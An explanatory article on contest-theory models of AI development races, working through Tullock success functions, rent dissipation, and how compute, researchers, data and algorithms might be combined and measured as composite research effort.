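# Contest models of AI races in which effort combines compute, researchers, data and algorithms

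## What a research contest is and how a single input decides it

In economics, a contest is a game in which rivals spend resources they cannot recover to raise their chance of winning a prize. Gordon Tullock gave the theory its usual form in 1980, in work on people who bid for political favours, and economists have since applied it to lawsuits, wars, election campaigns and patent races. More recently they have used it to model competition among companies and countries developing advanced AI. An AI laboratory's research uses compute (the processing power of specialised chips), researchers, data and algorithms. A contest model that includes all four can show how much each contributes to winning and which one a laboratory should spend its next dollar on.

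Corchón's survey, *The theory of contests*, builds every contest from the same parts: rivals, the effort each chooses before anyone receives the prize, a cost function for that effort, and a contest success function that turns everyone's efforts into probabilities of winning. A contest differs from an ordinary purchase in that the losers pay too. He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity of Tullock Contests*, give the example of drug companies that invest billions in a new medicine. Only the first to invent it wins the exclusive right to sell it, and the others do not recover their investment.

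AI spending doesn't fit this exactly, because a laboratory that falls behind still owns its chips and can rent them out or use them to serve customers. The model should count only what the research uses up: salaries, electricity, and the rent or lost value of the chips while they were in use.

### The success function

Write x₁ and x₂ for the efforts of two rivals, with effort measured in money for now. Tullock's success function gives rival 1 this probability of winning:

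p₁ = x₁ʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ)

If neither side spends anything, each wins half the time. The exponent r measures how decisive the contest is. The odds of winning are p₁/p₂ = (x₁/x₂)ʳ, so a one per cent lead in effort raises them by about r per cent. At r = 0, effort makes no difference and each side has an even chance. At r = 1, the contest is a lottery in which each unit of money buys one ticket. As r grows without limit, the side that spends even slightly more becomes certain to win, a case economists call an all-pay auction.

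Stergios Skaperdas proved in 1996 that only this formula meets certain conditions, and Derek Clark and Christian Riis extended the proof in 1998. A rival's own effort must raise its chances, and the others' efforts must lower them. Scaling up everyone's effort by the same factor must not change anyone's chances. The odds between two rivals must not depend on who else takes part. Corchón considers this last condition debatable and gives the example of a three-team sports league in which one team wins the title half the time when all three play, but every time when the third stays out. The problem does not arise with only two rivals.

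### Solving the contest

Let V be the value of the prize. Rival 1 chooses x₁ to make its expected winnings, less its spending, as large as possible:

V · x₁ʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ) − x₁

It should keep spending until one more unit of money buys exactly one more unit of expected winnings. Setting the derivative to zero gives that point:

V · r · x₁ʳ⁻¹ · x₂ʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ)² = 1

The rivals are identical, so look for a solution in which both spend the same amount x. The top of the fraction becomes V · r · x²ʳ⁻¹ and the bottom becomes 4x²ʳ. What remains is rV/(4x) = 1, and so

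x = rV/4.

Each rival spends rV/4, so together they spend rV/2. The ratio of total spending to the prize, which economists call rent dissipation, is r/2.

In a hypothetical contest between two laboratories, the prize is worth 100 and decisiveness is 1. Each laboratory spends 25 and wins half the time, so on average it collects 50 and keeps 25 after subtracting its spending. Together they spend 50, so rent dissipation is one half. Neither gains by changing its spending while the other still spends 25. A laboratory that raises its spending to 30 wins 54.5 per cent of the time and keeps 24.5 on average, and one that cuts its spending to 20 wins 44.4 per cent of the time and keeps 24.4.

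Both laboratories would gain from an agreement to spend less. If each spent 5, each would still win half the time and would keep 45 on average. But if one spends 5, the other does best to spend about 17.4, which wins 78 per cent of the time and leaves it with about 60 on average. This incentive drives spending back up to 25 each, and although they then spend 40 more in total, each still wins half the time.

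The table repeats the arithmetic for other values of r, with the prize still at 100.

| Decisiveness r | Each laboratory spends | Rent dissipation | Each keeps, on average | Chance of winning for a laboratory that outspends its rival two to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 25% | 37.5 | 59% |
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 67% |
| 1.5 | 37.5 | 75% | 12.5 | 74% |
| 2 | 50 | 100% | 0 | 80% |

The table stops at 2 because a symmetric equilibrium in which both rivals choose a fixed spending level exists only when r is at most 2. Above 2, spending rV/4 would cost each rival more than it could expect to win, so it would rather spend nothing. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) showed in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* that the rivals then randomise their spending, and that expected total spending never exceeds the prize.

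Total spending equals a larger share of the prize when there are more rivals. In Corchón's version for n identical rivals, with r no higher than 1, each spends r(n − 1)V/n² in money. Three laboratories competing for a prize of 100 at r = 1 would spend 22.2 each and 66.7 in total. Spending does not depend on the price of effort. If effort becomes twice as expensive for everybody, each rival buys half as much and spends the same amount.

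Baye and colleagues review a laboratory experiment by Edward Millner and Michael Pratt, published in 1989, in which subjects competed for a prize of eight dollars. At r = 1 the theory predicts that each subject spends 2 dollars. They spent 2.24 on average, so total spending was 56 per cent of the prize rather than the predicted 50. At r = 3 total spending was 84 per cent of the prize, which is consistent with the limit that Baye and colleagues proved and far below the 150 per cent that a careless use of rV/4 would give. The simple solution is therefore roughly right for people playing for small stakes under rules they know, but it may not hold for companies competing for billions under rules nobody has written down.

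### Contests in models of AI development

AI development resembles a contest because laboratories commit money before anyone knows who will lead, and spending more improves a laboratory's chances without guaranteeing that it will lead. There is also a formal reason to model it as one. In a 2003 result that He and colleagues cite, Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe found conditions under which patent races and innovation tournaments are strategically equivalent to a Tullock contest. Where those conditions hold, a modeller can use the short Tullock formula without modelling who discovers what and when.

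Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, use a contest to ask how far two rival firms will push a dangerous technology before they stop. Each firm's technology advances at a constant speed until the firm stops for good. While a firm operates, it earns a share of a prize, and its share is

e^(γx₁) / (e^(γx₁) + e^(γx₂)),

where x₁ and x₂ are now the two firms' levels of technology. This is the logit form of a success function, in which the gap between the rivals matters and their ratio does not. It is a close relative of Tullock's: if a firm's technology level is the logarithm of its accumulated effort, the two formulas coincide and γ is the decisiveness r. The prize itself also grows with the firm's own technology, at a rate β. Against these gains stands a disaster that would end both firms' profits for ever, and whose likelihood rises with the level of the more advanced firm.

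When two firms are level, a small advance by one raises its profits at the proportional rate β + γ/2, where β comes from the larger prize and γ/2 from customers taken from the rival. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the rate of disaster equals β + γ/2. A higher γ therefore raises this ceiling. With the parameter values from one of their illustrations (β = 0.3, and a disaster rate that starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at rate 0.4), their formula puts the ceiling at a technology level of about 1.0 when γ is 0 and the firms split the prize evenly whatever they do. At γ = 1 it is about 3.5. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there are also equilibria in which neither ever stops.

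Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies a logit contest to arrival dates. Three laboratories choose how much of their compute to put into capability research during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving early wins customers, but hurrying raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every laboratory's stake. In Gan's main case, a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5, which raises its chance of beating two rivals who are level with each other from a third to 55 per cent. The laboratories put 50 per cent of their compute into research and finish in 18 months. If the contest is half as decisive, they put in 8 per cent and take about 29 months. If it is twice as decisive, they put in 95 per cent, the most the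 model allows, and finish in under 15 months.

These results show how much depends on decisiveness, but they do not measure it. Gan set the contest's sensitivity so that the laboratories would choose 50 per cent, the share the scenario had already assumed.

Other current models use the same device for different choices. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries choose between racing and a moratorium, and the odds of victory follow a logistic function of the frontrunner's lead in capability. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety.

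### Where the picture is doubtful

The textbook contest has one winner. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (April 2026), however, described a market in which the lead had passed from OpenAI to Google to Anthropic within months and many insiders were betting that several laboratories would win. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* similarly argues that countries' leads on benchmarks flip monthly and confer no lasting advantage.

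This objection weakens the metaphor more than the mathematics, because p₁ can stand for a share of the prize as well as for a probability of winning all of it. Corchón notes both readings, and Fudenberg and Koh use the share. A rival that is indifferent to risk values a sure 50 as much as an even chance of 100, so it spends the same either way. The stakes shrink if the laboratory that comes second still earns something. If it earns 40 and the winner earns 100, the two compete over a difference of 60, and at r = 1 each spends 15 instead of 25. When p₁ is a share, r describes how strongly a lead in effort tilts market shares. That could be hard to estimate in AI, where customers who can switch easily may leave a lagging laboratory quickly and return as quickly once it catches up.

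A fixed prize is harder to defend. Corchón allows the prize to grow with the rivals' combined effort, as it would if better AI enlarged the whole market. If each unit of combined effort in the example adds 0.2 to the prize of 100, each laboratory spends 31.25. A prize that depends on the margin of victory is more awkward for the model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that losing such a race is much less frightening if AI does not give the winner a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly a lead big enough to overpower everyone else. On that view, a narrow win might be worth little and a wide one nearly everything. The basic contest awards 100 whatever the margin, so it probably understates the incentive to build a long lead for anyone who expects such an advantage, and overstates the stakes for anyone who does not.

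Whether an AI race has a finish line is disputed. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that military and commercial AI competition has no endpoint, and that what one side learns soon reaches the other. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, likewise objects to the American government's view that there is a single finish line and a single victor. The best argument for a finish line is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system that improves its own successors might turn a short lead into a permanent one. Arbel and Tokson consider this argument but doubt it, because returns to research usually diminish and because hardware and electricity would hold the leader back. Both reasons are claims about inputs, so they cannot be tested in a model without inputs.

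The missing finish line matters more in some models than in others. Gan's model needs one because it awards the prize according to arrival dates, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's does not because its firms earn profits continuously as long as no disaster occurs. A modeller can also treat the one-shot contest as a single year of a longer competition, though that ignores any contribution this year's research makes to next year's.

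### Effort is not for sale

The objections so far concern the prize, but the formula above also oversimplifies spending. Laboratories buy chips, hire people and pay for data, and the formula counts only the total. A laboratory that spent its whole 25 on chips and employed nobody would still, by that formula, win half the time against a rival that spent the same amount on a sensible mix. Fudenberg and Koh's firms do not buy anything, since their technology advances at a fixed speed. Gan's laboratories allocate compute, but the model does not include researchers.

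So nobody can use these models to work out how a laboratory's odds would change if a government halved the laboratory's chip supply, because that depends on whether more researchers or better data could make up the loss, and at what price. To account for this, a modeller has to replace x in the success function with composite effort, Z, which is the single quantity of research effort that a laboratory produces from all its inputs.

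The two invented laboratories still compete for a prize of 100, decisiveness is still 1, and each laboratory still spends 25. Composite effort now has three purchased inputs, each with an input share, which is the percentage rise in composite effort from a one per cent rise in that input alone. The shares are 0.6 for compute, 0.3 for researchers and 0.1 for data, and every input has a price of 1. Algorithms, the methods that determine how much research the other inputs can yield, multiply composite effort by 1 for both laboratories, so neither starts with an advantage. All these figures are invented.

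If one laboratory obtains one per cent more compute and nothing else changes, its composite effort rises by 0.6 per cent. Its odds of winning rise by the same proportion, so its chance goes from 50 to about 50.15 per cent. The decisiveness of compute, which is r times its input share, is therefore 0.6. At r = 2 it would be 1.2.

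## Listing and measuring the inputs: compute, researchers, data and algorithms

An input share, such as 0.6 for compute, is meaningful only once the modeller has defined the input and decided how to measure it. The main danger is counting something twice, which the modeller can mostly avoid by recording each thing once, at the point where the laboratory pays an outsider for it. Text that a laboratory buys from a publisher then counts as data, while text it generates with its own models counts as compute, because it paid for chip time. A chemist who writes practice problems for a model counts as data if a supplier sells the problems, and as staff if the laboratory employs her.

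Algorithms don't fit the rule, since a laboratory mostly makes them out of the other inputs or picks them up from other people.

| Input | Unit | Who supplies it | Does one laboratory's use deprive the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | One year's work by an Nvidia H100 chip or its equivalent | Chip makers and cloud companies | Yes |
| Researchers | One year's work by a full-time researcher | The researchers, through the job market | Yes |
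| Data | Tokens (fragments of text), or hours of expert work | Publishers, labelling firms, the laboratory's own users | Mostly not, except for exclusive licences and experts' time |
| Algorithms | An index of how far they cut the compute needed for a given result, with a base year at 1 | The laboratory's own research, publications, people who change jobs | No |

The property in the last column determines how the rivals affect each other outside the success function. When one laboratory rents a chip or hires a researcher, that chip or researcher is unavailable to the other, but both can use the same algorithm at once unless secrecy or delay prevents it.

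### Dividing compute by what it is for

Laboratories use many kinds of chip, so a count needs a common unit such as the H100-equivalent. Electrical power is easier to find out, but it understates growth in processing power because newer chips do more with the same electricity. OpenAI reported that the capacity of its data centres roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's processing power roughly quadrupled each year. Epoch AI's middle estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The figure for DeepMind could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

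These totals cover three activities. A laboratory runs experiments to find out which ideas work, does the final training run for the model it releases, and serves that model to users. Experiments and training help it win the race for the next model. Serving users isn't research effort, though the revenue may pay for research later.

Few figures are available for how AI companies split compute spending among training, research and serving users. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on serving users in 2024, according to documents it showed investors that September. It also reported $1 billion for research compute, after spreading the cost over several years. Epoch AI guessed that "several" meant two, so it doubled the research figure. It then combined research and training into $5 billion of R&D, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates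 the two.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared this total with the cost of final training runs. They did the same for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. They estimated the cost of a run by dividing the number of operations it took by the number a chip completes per hour in practice, then multiplying by the hourly rental price. For example, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 11 million chip-hours on chips that have a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieve a quarter of it. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $22 million.

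Final training runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a single model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, it falls to about 12 per cent. Experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the actual computation than of the spending, because chips are idle more often during experiments than during final runs.

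A modeller who counts final runs together with experiments therefore makes a modest error, which largely cancels if both rivals devote the same fraction to final runs, because the odds depend on the ratio of their efforts. Including the chips that serve users causes a larger error, because their share of compute varies a lot. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and serving in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Using reported projections, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on serving, so R&D took about 60 per cent. In the first half of 2026, R&D took at least 66 per cent of Anthropic's $8.95 billion in compute spending, and paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

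OpenAI had 46 per cent more total compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025. If each company divided its chips between R&D and other uses in December in the same proportions as its spending over the year, OpenAI's lead in R&D compute was about 21 per cent. In the running example, with everything else equal, a 46 per cent lead gives the leader a 56 per cent chance of winning, and a 21 per cent lead gives it a 53 per cent chance.

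### Algorithms as a stock

A chip-year is gone once the laboratory has spent it. An algorithm lasts, and the laboratory can use it on every chip it has. Economists would call algorithms a stock and the year's research effort a flow that adds to it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the addition with an idea-production equation:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

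- A is the quality of the laboratory's algorithms, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves.
- K is research compute and L is research labour. F combines them into a single quantity of effort, and doubling both doubles it. It is composite effort with data left out.
- λ, which is at most 1, allows for crowding. Teams that work at the same time duplicate each other or wait for each other's results. If λ is 0.5, twice the effort speeds up progress by only 41 per cent.
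- φ describes whether a given percentage improvement gets harder to find as algorithms improve. Dividing the equation by A gives a growth rate of θ · A^(φ−1) · F^λ. At φ = 1, constant effort produces constant percentage growth. At φ = 0.5, a laboratory whose algorithms are already four times as good improves them at half the rate.
- θ is a constant that sets the scale.

The model can represent both of Arbel and Tokson's doubts about a permanent lead. Diminishing returns to research correspond to a low φ or λ, and the limit set by hardware enters through K in F. The equation leaves out an effect that Whitfill and Wu mention. Algorithms can lose value as models grow, because what worked for a small model may work badly for a large one.

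In the equation, this year's researchers produce this year's improvement in algorithms (A), so a modeller who credits a laboratory with both counts the same work twice. The composite for a given year should therefore use the algorithms the laboratory had at the start of that year.

There are two common ways to put them in. Algorithms can multiply everything, as they do in the running example:

Z = A · F(K, L, D)

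where D is data. Or they can multiply compute only:

Z = F(A · K, L, D)

Suppose one laboratory starts with algorithms 10 per cent better than its rival's, and the two are otherwise identical. In the first version, its composite effort is 10 per cent higher and it wins 52.4 per cent of the time. In the second, the advantage has the same effect as 10 per cent more chips. With compute's share still at 0.6, the laboratory's composite effort is 5.9 per cent higher and it wins 51.4 per cent of the time.

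The compute-only version matches the usual way of measuring algorithms, which is by the chips they save, and the product A · K is called effective compute. The version in which A multiplies every input suits know-how that also saves people's time, such as knowing which experiments aren't worth running. If better algorithms save only chips, that version overstates how much they help a laboratory that is short of researchers.

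Whitfill and Wu consider a third possibility, in which better algorithms don't help with experiments at all. Perhaps what researchers need is experiments close to the size of the largest models. The number a laboratory can run is then

E = x · K_res / K_tra

where K_res is research compute, K_tra is the compute that goes into training frontier models, and x is the gain from learning on small versions. A laboratory whose research compute equals a third of its training compute, and which can learn from runs a thousandth of full size, gets about 333 experiments. If better algorithms make research chips and training chips more effective in the same proportion, E does not change. Nor does it change if the laboratory acquires ten times the chips for both purposes. The choice between chips and experiments as the unit turns out to decide whether researchers appear able to replace compute.

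### AI systems as researchers

An AI system that does research belongs under labour, even though the laboratory pays for it in chips. Whitfill and Wu write

L = H + A · K_inf / c

where H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the compute that runs AI systems on research tasks, and c is the compute needed, with base-year algorithms, to run one system that does a researcher's job. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and sets aside 100,000 chips for AI researchers that need 100 chips each. It has the equivalent of 2,000 researchers. If its algorithms become twice as good, the same chips run 2,000 AI researchers, and the total rises to 3,000 although the laboratory has hired nobody.

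If a contest model counts AI systems as researchers, it has to subtract the chips that run them from research compute, or it counts those chips twice. This is hard to do from published accounts. For example, Anthropic's R&D spending includes its own staff's use of Claude, and the company doesn't disclose how it divides its compute between training and research.

When the equation includes AI labour, better algorithms produce more research labour, which produces better algorithms. If AI researchers come to outnumber people, the number of chips stays fixed, and labour keeps a constant input share s, then labour grows in proportion to A and the speed of improvement is proportional to A^(φ + sλ). Growth accelerates without limit only if φ + sλ exceeds 1. With the example's share of 0.3 for researchers and no crowding (λ = 1), φ would have to exceed 0.7. Whitfill and Wu show that the condition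 eases to φ + λ > 1 if labour readily replaces compute, and tightens to φ > 1 if it does not. They find φ > 1 fairly implausible, since even a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

The formula assumes an AI that can do everything a researcher does. Anthropic's figures are limited evidence that such an AI is close, because they are self-reported in a document meant to sell shares and they count only code. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reported that Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Research also involves choosing questions, designing experiments and waiting for the results, so a company can write far more code without learning much faster.

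Outside assessments are more modest but weaker as evidence. In April, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) called the gains from using AI to speed up AI research "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years. This was a judgement rather than a measurement, and it came five months before Anthropic's September figure. Hiring offers an indirect check. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170 per cent in the year to September 2026, to roughly 5,300, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. A company that could replace a researcher with a few chips would have little reason to recruit that fast, unless most of the new staff sell Claude or support customers.

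The difference has a large effect on the model's results. If 90 per cent were literally the share of research labour done by AI, AI would have multiplied the laboratory's labour by ten. If only one laboratory in the example had this advantage and the researchers' share stayed at 0.3, its composite effort would double and it would win 67 per cent of the time. If "noticeable" means 10 per cent more labour, which is a guess, the laboratory would win 50.7 per cent of the time.

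### Headcounts, prices and quality

Whitfill and Wu assembled yearly figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They acknowledge that their headcounts include operations and product staff as well as researchers. This matters only if the mix changes over time, which it probably does. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's spending on sales and marketing grew 16-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its R&D spending grew about fivefold. Much of the sales budget goes to cloud companies that resell Claude, so this is only weak evidence of a change in staff mix.

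Comparisons of spending have the same problem, because staff costs include salespeople as well as researchers. Epoch AI found that MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on all staff in the first three quarters of 2025, a ratio of 3.0. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on all staff in the first half of that year, a ratio of 2.5. Excluding salespeople would raise both ratios.

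Pay is harder to measure than headcount. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* puts Anthropic's personnel costs for the third quarter of 2026 at about $322,000 per employee, but stock made up an estimated $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion total. Without stock, the figure is about $115,000. Whitfill and Wu used salaries and assumed that they are a constant 40 per cent of total pay, which is unlikely because the value of stock moves with the company's valuation. Some differences in pay also reflect skill. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. If they are also better researchers, the price of a given amount of research talent differs by less than a factor of two.

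For compute, Whitfill and Wu used the hourly rent of the chips each laboratory probably had. This fits OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of their hardware. It fits DeepMind less well because its parent company, Google, owns a very large number of chips, and the cost of an owned chip is its loss of value plus the power it draws. In a competitive market, rent should match the cost of ownership, but Nvidia dominates the chip market. Whitfill and Wu cite an Epoch study that found the two methods of costing chips give fairly similar answers.

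Even a laboratory that rents all its compute doesn't pay a single price. Anthropic blamed its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on $5 billion of short-term capacity, which cost significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. When a laboratory decides whether to buy more compute, the relevant price is that of the next chip, which for Anthropic seems to have been the higher short-term price. The cost of using a chip already under contract is what it could have earned in another use. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in nearly $7 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute to serve customers, and it said that demand exceeded its supply. Taking a chip away from customers to run an experiment may therefore cost it several times the rent, although one more chip would presumably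 earn less than the average.

The figure for research compute is the least reliable. Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of the compute used to train each laboratory's models, for every laboratory and every year, based on a single report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI's other R&D compute that year cost more than nine times as much as its final training runs. Comparisons between years would still hold if the error were the same factor everywhere, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that estimates based on the one-third figure could be badly wrong if the proportion changed as models grew.

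Data is easy to count twice because better data and better algorithms both let a developer get good results with less compute. According to Epoch AI, the open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers trained it partly on the outputs of other models, so part of the compute saving came from better data. A modeller who measures algorithms by the compute they save has already counted that part. In the running example, a 10 per cent improvement in one laboratory's data, with a share of 0.1, raises its composite effort by about 1 per cent. Counting the improvement again as an algorithmic gain raises that to nearly 2 per cent. To avoid this, the modeller can either count tokens without adjusting for quality and assign all quality gains to the algorithm index, or adjust the tokens for quality and measure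 algorithms only on a fixed set of data.

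## Choosing the function that combines the inputs

In the formula Z = A · F(K, L, D), algorithms A multiply a combination F of compute K, researchers L and data D. The modeller has to choose F, which determines how well one input can make up for a shortage of another, and therefore how much a laboratory's chance of winning falls if it loses half its chips.

The candidate functions are easiest to compare around a base point, a mix of inputs at which they all give the same composite effort. In the running example each laboratory spends 25, and splitting that in proportion to the input shares gives a base point of 15 units of compute, 7.5 of researchers and 2.5 of data. Let k, l and d be a laboratory's compute, researchers and data divided by their base amounts, so k = 0.5 means half the base compute. At the base point k, l and d all equal 1, and composite effort is set to 1 as well.

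| Function | Composite effort Z | σ | Z with no compute | Z with no data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.6k + 0.3l + 0.1d | infinite | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| CES, substitutes | (0.6√k + 0.3√l + 0.1√d)² | 2 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Cobb-Douglas | k^0.6 · l^0.3 · d^0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CES, complements | 1 / (0.6/k + 0.3/l + 0.1/d) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Leontief | the smallest of k, l and d | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five belong to the CES family, whose general formula is

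Z = (0.6k^ρ + 0.3l^ρ + 0.1d^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input replaces another. The formula becomes Cobb-Douglas as σ approaches 1 and Leontief as σ approaches 0. Without a base point, the weights would depend on the units, so a modeller who switched from chip-years to chip-hours would have to recalculate them. Changing σ would also move the starting point, so comparisons between different values of σ would be meaningless.

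In the additive case, an extra chip adds the same amount of composite effort however many researchers there are to use it. In the Cobb-Douglas case, one per cent more compute always raises effort by 0.6 per cent. With other values of σ, compute's input share is 0.6 at the base point. As compute gets scarcer, the share rises if the inputs are complements and falls if they are substitutes. The Leontief function does not depend on the shares. At the base point, one per cent more compute alone adds no effort, while one per cent less cuts effort by one per cent.

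### Adding efforts together

Hausken (2016), in *Additive Multi-Effort Contests*, uses a more flexible sum in which each effort x has its own weight w and exponent m:

f = w₁ · x₁^m₁ + w₂ · x₂^m₂ + …

Rival 1 then wins with probability f₁/(f₁ + f₂). If all the exponents equal the same m, and m is below 1, this is a CES contest with σ = 1/(1 − m) and decisiveness r = m. At m = 0.5, σ is 2 and r is 0.5. The value of m therefore controls both how well researchers replace chips and how strongly a research lead raises the odds, although there is no reason for the two to be linked. A modeller who wants σ = 2 and r = 1 has to keep m at 0.5 and square each rival's sum.

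If the exponents differ, the size of the industry affects each laboratory's chance of winning. Suppose compute has an exponent of 1, researchers have 0.5, and both weights are 1. A laboratory with 4 units of compute and 1 researcher and a laboratory with 1 unit of compute and 16 researchers both score 5, so each wins half the time. If both have four times as much of everything, they score 18 and 12, and the compute-heavy one wins 60 per cent of the time. That could be realistic if researchers in large teams get in each other's way, but no single r describes such a contest.

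Additive and multiplicative models also give different predictions about what happens when rivals gain a new way to compete. If two rivals compete for a prize of 100 with a single effort of exponent 1, each spends 25. Suppose they gain a second effort with an exponent of 0.5 and a weight of 4. If it adds to the first, each rival spends 17 on the first effort and 4 on the second, by Hausken's formulas. Each saves 4 because the second effort is a cheaper way to reach the same score. If the second effort multiplies the first instead, its exponent adds to the decisiveness of the contest, which rises from 1 to 1.5, and each rival spends 37.5 in total.

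### Why the axioms lead to Cobb-Douglas

Arbatskaya and Mialon (2010), in *Multi-activity contests*, extended the proofs of Skaperdas and of Clark and Riis from one effort to several. In plain words, their main axioms are:

1. Chances are never negative and never add up to more than one. A rival that uses every input has some chance, and a rival that uses none has no chance. If anyone uses every input, the chances add up to exactly one.
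2. The odds between two rivals do not depend on what a third one does.
3. A contest between two rivals is the same as a contest among three in which the third does nothing.
4. More of any input never lowers a rival's chance, and raises it when both rivals use every input.
5. If both rivals multiply their use of one input by the same factor, their chances do not change.

Axioms 1 to 3 give the familiar form p₁ = f₁/(f₁ + f₂), in which f₁ depends only on rival 1's inputs and f₂ only on rival 2's. They do not restrict how the inputs combine inside f. Axiom 5 does. Suppose both rivals multiply their compute by λ. Their odds must stay the same:

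f₁(λK₁, L₁) / f₂(λK₂, L₂) = f₁(K₁, L₁) / f₂(K₂, L₂)

Rearranging puts each rival on its own side:

f₁(λK₁, L₁) / f₁(K₁, L₁) = f₂(λK₂, L₂) / f₂(K₂, L₂)

The left side does not involve rival 2's inputs and the right side does not involve rival 1's, yet the two are equal whatever the rivals choose. Both must therefore equal a number that depends only on λ. Doubling compute has to multiply f by the same factor for a laboratory with ten researchers as for one with ten thousand. Since doubling and then tripling is the same as multiplying by six, the factor for 6 must be the factor for 2 times the factor for 3. The only increasing function with this property for every pair of numbers is a power, λ^α. The same argument applies to researchers and data, and so

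f = γ · K^α₁ · L^α₂ · D^α₃.

This is a Cobb-Douglas function. Each input's exponent is its decisiveness. In the running example, these are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The constant γ can differ between rivals, so it can represent one having better algorithms. Arbatskaya and Mialon rule out such differences with a further axiom of symmetry.

The argument therefore depends on axiom 5. Arbatskaya and Mialon defend it by pointing out that the result then doesn't depend on units, such as whether effort is measured in hours or minutes. But any function written around a base point has that property, because a new unit changes both the input and its base amount. A real doubling of everyone's chips is different because it changes the inputs but not the base amounts.

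A laboratory with twice the base amount of compute and a rival with four times the base number of researchers, both otherwise at the base point, have equal chances of winning under Cobb-Douglas. Their chances stay equal if a new generation of chips doubles the compute of both. If the inputs are complements with σ = 0.5, the doubling lowers the compute-rich laboratory's chance from 52.5 to 46.3 per cent, because its rival's researchers had been short of compute. With σ = 2, the doubling raises that chance from 48.0 to 51.6 per cent.

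So axiom 5 amounts to assuming that σ is 1, which is a claim about how AI research works and not a neutral requirement of fairness or consistency. The assumption matters little when the rivals use inputs in the same proportions, because doubling both sides' compute then leaves the odds unchanged under every function in the table. It is doubtful for a race between a laboratory with plenty of chips and one that export controls have forced to rely on its staff. Arbatskaya and Mialon suggest relaxing the axiom in future work. Hausken replaces it with a weaker one, under which the odds stay the same if both rivals' total scores change by the same factor, but any function satisfies that condition. His additive form has no comparable derivation, since two of his other axioms assume it.

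### Whether every input is indispensable

Under Cobb-Douglas, a laboratory with no data is certain to lose to one that has some of everything, however many chips it owns. Hausken objects that this becomes less realistic as the list of inputs gets longer. His example is a presidential campaign, which hires speech writers, political analysts, telephone operators and people to knock on doors, but can win without some of these efforts. If a modeller split data into licensed text, expert-written problems and user feedback, a laboratory that bought no licensed text would have no chance under Cobb-Douglas.

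One reply is to group inputs that can replace each other before applying Cobb-Douglas. Licensed text and expert-written problems can be added into a single quantity of data, just as Whitfill and Wu add human and AI researchers into a single quantity of labour. Every serious laboratory has compute, researchers and data in this broad sense, so none of these inputs is ever zero. When an input's share is small, composite effort also falls slowly until that input is very close to zero. With a share of 0.1, a laboratory that loses 99 per cent of its data keeps 63 per cent of its composite effort and wins 39 per cent of the time.

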